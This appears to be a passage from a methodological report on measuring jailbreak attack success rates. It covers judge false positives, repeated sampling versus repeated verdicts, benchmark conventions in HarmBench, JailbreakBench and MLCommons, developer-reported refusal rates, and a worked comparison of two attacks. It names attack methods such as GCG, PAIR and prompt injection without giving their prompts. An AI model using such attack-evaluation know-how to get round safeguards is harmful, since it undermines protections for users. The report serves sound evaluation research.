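Attacks that make many attempts gain the most from the judge's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from first place to last.

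Multiplying in this way can overcorrect. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of a real success. If the responses are independent, the chance of at least one real success rises to 71% with five flagged responses and 92% with ten. The paper therefore advises collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

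A more direct remedy is for a person to read the flagged responses, as Beyer and colleagues recommend for attacks with many attempts. At an FPR of 2%, that person would read about two responses per harmless request instead of 100. This removes the false positives that the reader recognises, but it doesn't find the successes that the judge missed.

### New responses or repeated verdicts?

A tester can spend extra effort on new responses or on further verdicts for the old ones. Let J(r) be the probability that the judge counts response r as a success, V the variance of J(r) between responses to one prompt, and W the mean of J(r) × (1 − J(r)), which measures the judge's random noise. With K responses and M independent verdicts on each, the averaged rate has the variance

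(V + W/M) / K

Sampling more responses reduces both terms, but repeating verdicts on the same response reduces only W. The two terms add up to p(1−p), so with one verdict per response the variance is the usual p(1−p)/K. To estimate W, the tester judges some responses twice and takes half the share of verdict pairs that disagree.

If a jailbreak judge were as noisy as the one in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, W would be about 0.032. For a prompt with p = 0.25, V would then be 0.156, and the standard errors would be:

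| Responses | Verdicts on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 2 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3.1 points |

Judging every response twice is worthwhile only if generating a new response uses more of the budget than 2V/W verdicts, which is about ten verdicts here. Otherwise, the tester should judge each response once and use the rest of the budget for new responses. Repeated verdicts make more sense when the responses are a fixed set, such as saved records from an earlier study.

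Repeated verdicts are also more useful when any success counts. If each verdict on a harmless response independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the majority of three verdicts is wrong only 0.12% of the time. The chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless responses then falls from 87% to 11%. If the judge always misreads the same 2% of responses, the majority is wrong as often as a single verdict and the chance stays at 87%. Judging the flagged responses a few more times shows which case is closer to the truth, since the judge will rarely flag a response again if the error was random but will keep flagging it if the error is consistent.

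## What do benchmarks and developers do now, and what should a comparison report?

Jailbreak papers still commonly test each attack prompt with one greedy response, a practice that two widely used benchmarks from 2024 helped establish. Beyer and colleagues note that these papers rarely report uncertainty. Newer work has started to add uncertainty intervals and human checks, but even the largest recent benchmark appears to use one response per prompt.

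### The convention of 2024

*HarmBench* (2024) combines 510 harmful requests, 400 of them without images, with a standard procedure for testing attacks. The tested model generates one response to each attack prompt by greedy decoding, which the designers chose to save computing time and because earlier papers had used it. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful requests and also uses greedy decoding, to make results reproducible.

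HarmBench cuts responses off at 512 tokens, and JailbreakBench at 150 by default. HarmBench found in its experiments that length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only searched for certain phrases. The same attack on the same model could therefore get different rates on the two benchmarks. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the full response, since that is what a user would see.

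In JailbreakBench's first results, an attack that combines a template with random search succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2, and three others succeeded on 0 to 3%. A single response per request is enough to show a difference that large. On Vicuna, the same four attacks were closer, at 90%, 89%, 80% and 69%. The top two differ by one request, and even the 11-point gap between third and fourth is only about 1.8 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. A reader could run a paired test, which isn't possible from the totals alone, because JailbreakBench stores the prompts, responses and verdicts for each attack.

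*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, reports Wilson intervals because several of its rates are near 0 or 1. For the same study, three people checked a subset of the automatic judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want papers, at a minimum, to report variant sensitivity with every ASR. They also propose union coverage, the share of requests that at least one configuration of an attack breaks. For PAIR with three templates on Mistral-7B, union coverage was 88%, while the best single template reached 69%. But union coverage also gives the attack more attempts at each request, because it counts a success with any of the three templates. Running the best template three times on each request would show how much of the increase comes from using different templates and how much from extra attempts.

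### MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the consortium's October 2026 benchmark, which uses 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. The researchers sent the requests to eight open-weight systems, first unchanged and then disguised by attacks. The results cover 11 attacks, whose details MLCommons keeps private so that developers can't train against them.

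The ASR in this benchmark is the share of responses that violate a published safety standard, so it is an average over responses, not the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Across all systems, 11.08% of responses to unchanged requests violated the standard, compared with 18.65% under attack. The resilience gap is the difference between these rates, 7.57 points.

Each test item is a single prompt and a single response. The published rates for unchanged requests fit this, because each category's rate is a whole number of responses out of 192, the total if eight systems each answered 24 requests once. For violent crimes, the rate of 1.56% is three responses out of 192. The Wilson interval is 0.5% to 4.5% if the responses are independent. An interval for the rate on new requests would probably be wider, since all 192 responses come from the same 24 requests.

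The 15-point gap for violent crimes is far too large for this noise to explain, but noise could explain some of the smaller gaps. The rate for suicide and self-harm rose 2 points under attack, from 14.1% to 16.1%, but the rate for unchanged requests alone has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Sexual content is the only category where attacks appeared to make the systems safer, by 2.6 points, and chance could explain that too.

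The benchmark reports no intervals. Maple, Yucel and colleagues explain that any margin they could give would cover sampling variation but not the evaluator's errors. They are also withholding each system's results by category until they can add margins of error. This limitation is a good reason for caution with results that could damage a developer's reputation or help an attacker, but a weaker reason for leaving intervals off the pooled results, because an interval labelled "sampling only" would still show which small gaps could be due to sampling alone.

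They cite Monteuuis and colleagues on how randomness in the attack, the model and the judge affects the ASR, but keep the measure because it is common and easy to interpret. They call this release a "design study", a first run that estimates how much variance each part of the test contributes, so that they can choose the sample sizes for the next run. Human labels, for example, varied less between labellers than between the systems that wrote the responses, so the next set of labelled responses should come from more systems. The 24 unchanged requests per category are the smallest sample in the test and the easiest to enlarge.

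If each prompt got only one response, the data can't show how many responses per prompt the next release needs. Collecting a second response to a random tenth of the prompts would fix this. If every request went through every attack on every system, the test has about 23,000 attack prompts, and 2,300 extra responses would be enough to estimate, to within about two percentage points, how often two responses to the same prompt get different verdicts.

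MLCommons tuned each attack on about 15 development requests and left these out of the results, which guards against configurations that do well by luck. One of the three models used for tuning was also among the eight tested systems, which may have made that system look weaker. Maple, Yucel and colleagues disclose this overlap. They also calculate that the system's grade would not change if they removed another affected attack, which used the same model to write its prompts.

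### How wrong is the MLCommons evaluator?

The automatic evaluator missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of non-violating ones. Maple, Yucel and colleagues measured these rates on 859 responses from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, with high agreement on the final verdict, and one person labelled each of the rest.

The two error rates can't both apply to all of the benchmark's responses. If the evaluator flagged 37.9% of all harmless responses, it would report a rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe system. The reported rates of 11% and 19% are far lower, and the usual correction formula would make them negative. The labelled responses were most likely much harder to judge than the benchmark's typical response, which may be a plain refusal. Readers therefore can't use these error rates to correct the results, and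 would need rates from a random sample of the benchmark's own responses.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against treating violation rates as precise, but consider the evaluator stable enough for relative grades. They grade a system by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference system. A ratio below 1.5 is "good" or better, 1.5 to 3 is "fair", and 3 or more is "poor". They expect the division to cancel part of the error that all systems share.

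Missed violations don't change the ratio between two systems' violation rates, because they lower both rates by the same proportion. But false positives add similar amounts to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference system has a true rate of 5% and another system has 15%, giving a ratio of 3 and a "poor" grade. If the evaluator catches 84% of violations and flags 10% of harmless responses, the measured rates are 13.7% and 21.1%. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the grade improves to "fair", even though the evaluator has the same error rates for both systems.

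### What do developers publish?

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap this large would be convincing even on a fairly small test. With 30 requests and one response to each, it would be about three standard errors.

A refusal rate alone isn't enough to determine how often a persistent attacker could succeed. With a refusal rate of 91.5%, even if every other response were harmful, ten attempts per request could succeed on anywhere from 8.5% to 59% of requests, depending on how evenly the harmful responses are spread across requests.

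Unclear counting rules can create even larger differences. The firm Digital Applied (2026) summarises a result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The test used prompt injection, an attack related to but distinct from jailbreaking, which hides instructions in material the model reads. The summary gives a success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If this is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, attackers almost never succeed, but if it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, they could succeed in up to 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The Beam report described earlier avoids this ambiguity by giving both rates.

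OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If the testers collected these requests because an older model had failed on them, the comparison would favour the newer model, and generating new responses from both models would remove only part of this advantage.

In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The warning is about alignment tests, but it applies equally to a jailbreak test in which the model refuses every time. Readers of such a result need to know how many responses it is based on and whether the claim covers only the tested requests or also similar ones. Keller and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of claim in their report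 for the US standards institute.

### Is repetition worth the cost?

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that attack research is already expensive and that larger tests could shut out academic groups with little computing power. But how much computation repeated sampling adds depends on the attack. In HarmBench, building one GCG prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on a data-centre chip, so a few extra responses would add little. The template attack with random search in JailbreakBench needed only two queries per request on Vicuna, because most of the work had gone into preparing the template. Ten more responses would take five times as many queries as the attack itself.

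For cheap attacks, money is usually better spent on new requests than on repeating old ones, until the test set runs out. A tester who can't afford to repeat everything can still repeat a random subset, as suggested for MLCommons, and use the results to decide whether more repetition would help.

A second objection, that important effects are large enough to show up in small samples, is right when the question is whether an attack works at all, or when the gap is as large as the one on Llama 2. Beyer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that convincingly demonstrated very high success rates with only 50 requests. But the objection doesn't apply to a gap as small as the one between 90% and 89% on Vicuna. A large gap can also come from an unfair comparison. Generation Exploitation led GCG by 58 points, but it had 392 chances per request, while GCG had one.

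Beyer and colleagues also mention a broader version of this objection, that machine learning has made rapid progress despite noisy and biased metrics. That may be true of a whole field, where later experiments can correct an early mistake, but it doesn't much help a developer who has to choose between two defences based on one test.

The strongest objection is that a red team needs only one working example, and Chouldechova and colleagues largely accept it. They exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which finds examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how often they occur. If a person confirms that a single response is harmful, that proves the model can produce it.

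A developer checking a fix needs to run the jailbreak prompt more than once. If the prompt worked 30% of the time before the fix, a single refusal afterwards is weak evidence that the fix helped, but ten refusals in a row would happen only 3% of the time if the fix had changed nothing.

Comparing models by their number of working jailbreaks also requires care. 0DIN, an AI security company, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Claude Fable 5. It treats the 11 as a minimum because it lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. The drop probably reflects real improvement, but its size depends on how long testers spent on each model and how often they tried each jailbreak.

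### A worked comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know which of two attacks succeeds more often per response on one open model. Attack A chooses among four fixed wordings for each request, and attack B repeatedly rewrites the request. The tester writes down the plan before collecting any results:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Which attack has the higher averaged success rate on requests of this kind? |
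| Settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, full-length responses, with the model version, number format and system prompt on record |
| Requests | n = 200, the whole of a public test set |
| Search for a prompt | 20 responses per request for each attack |
| Final test | K = 10 fresh responses to each chosen prompt |
| Second measure | Success within five attempts, using the fresh responses |
| Baseline | 25 responses to each unchanged request |
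| Judge | A language model at temperature zero that neither attack uses |
| Human check | One random fresh response per request and attack, 400 in total |

The baseline gets 25 responses because an attacker uses 20 to find a prompt and then five more to try the finished version. Both attacks get the same number of responses from the tested model, but attack B also uses a second model to rewrite prompts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting such extra calls, so the tester also publishes the total computing time for each attack.

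During its search, attack B gets at least one success on 148 of the 200 requests. The tester reports this number separately and leaves the search responses out of the success rates. The fresh responses give these results:

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged success rate, judge's verdicts | 31.0% | 24.5% | 6.5 points (1.5 to 11.5) |
| Averaged success rate, corrected by human labels | 30.0% | 24.0% | 6.0 points (−1.2 to 13.2) |
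| Success within five attempts, judge's verdicts | 63.7% | 54.1% | 9.6 points (2.3 to 16.9) |

For the first row, the tester subtracts attack B's score from attack A's on each request. The 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.36, so the standard error is 0.36/√200, or 2.5 points, and the margin is ±5.0 points. With one response per prompt, the margin would have been about ±8.4 points, too wide to detect the lead. Unlimited responses per prompt would have narrowed the margin only to ±4.4 points.

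In the human check, 60 of attack A's 200 labelled responses were successes. The judge labelled 54 of those 60 as successes, along with 8 of the 140 failures. For attack B, it labelled 41 of the 48 successes and 8 of the 152 failures as successes. The judge's error rates therefore appear similar for the two attacks, though samples of this size could miss a difference.

To correct the averaged rates, the tester subtracts the judge's verdict on each request's labelled response from the human label, then adds the result to that request's score. This correction is unbiased with respect to the human labels because the labelled response is chosen at random from the ten. The tester then calculates the paired difference and its interval as before. The corrected lead is almost the same, but the interval now includes zero because only one response per request has a human label. Labelling three responses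 per request would narrow the margin from ±7.2 to about ±5.8 points, if the judge's mistakes are independent.

The five-attempt rates are probably too high. With a false positive rate of 5 to 6%, the judge would wrongly flag at least one of five harmless responses about a quarter of the time, if its mistakes are independent. The tester should have people read the flagged responses before drawing conclusions from that row. With the same judge, the unchanged requests succeed in 2.1% of responses, and 19% of them succeed at least once in 25 attempts, so both attacks do more than give the attacker extra chances.

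The tester could conclude: "Attack A had the higher success rate according to the judge. After correction with human labels, its estimated lead is 6 points, but the data don't rule out a small lead for attack B."

Finally, the tester saves one row for every response, with the request, attack, prompt identifier, random seed, settings, judge's verdict and any human label. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison without such detailed records, and had to run new experiments for their own case study. To keep the attack prompts private, the tester can publish these rows without the prompts or responses, and readers can still recalculate the paired interval or apply another counting rule.
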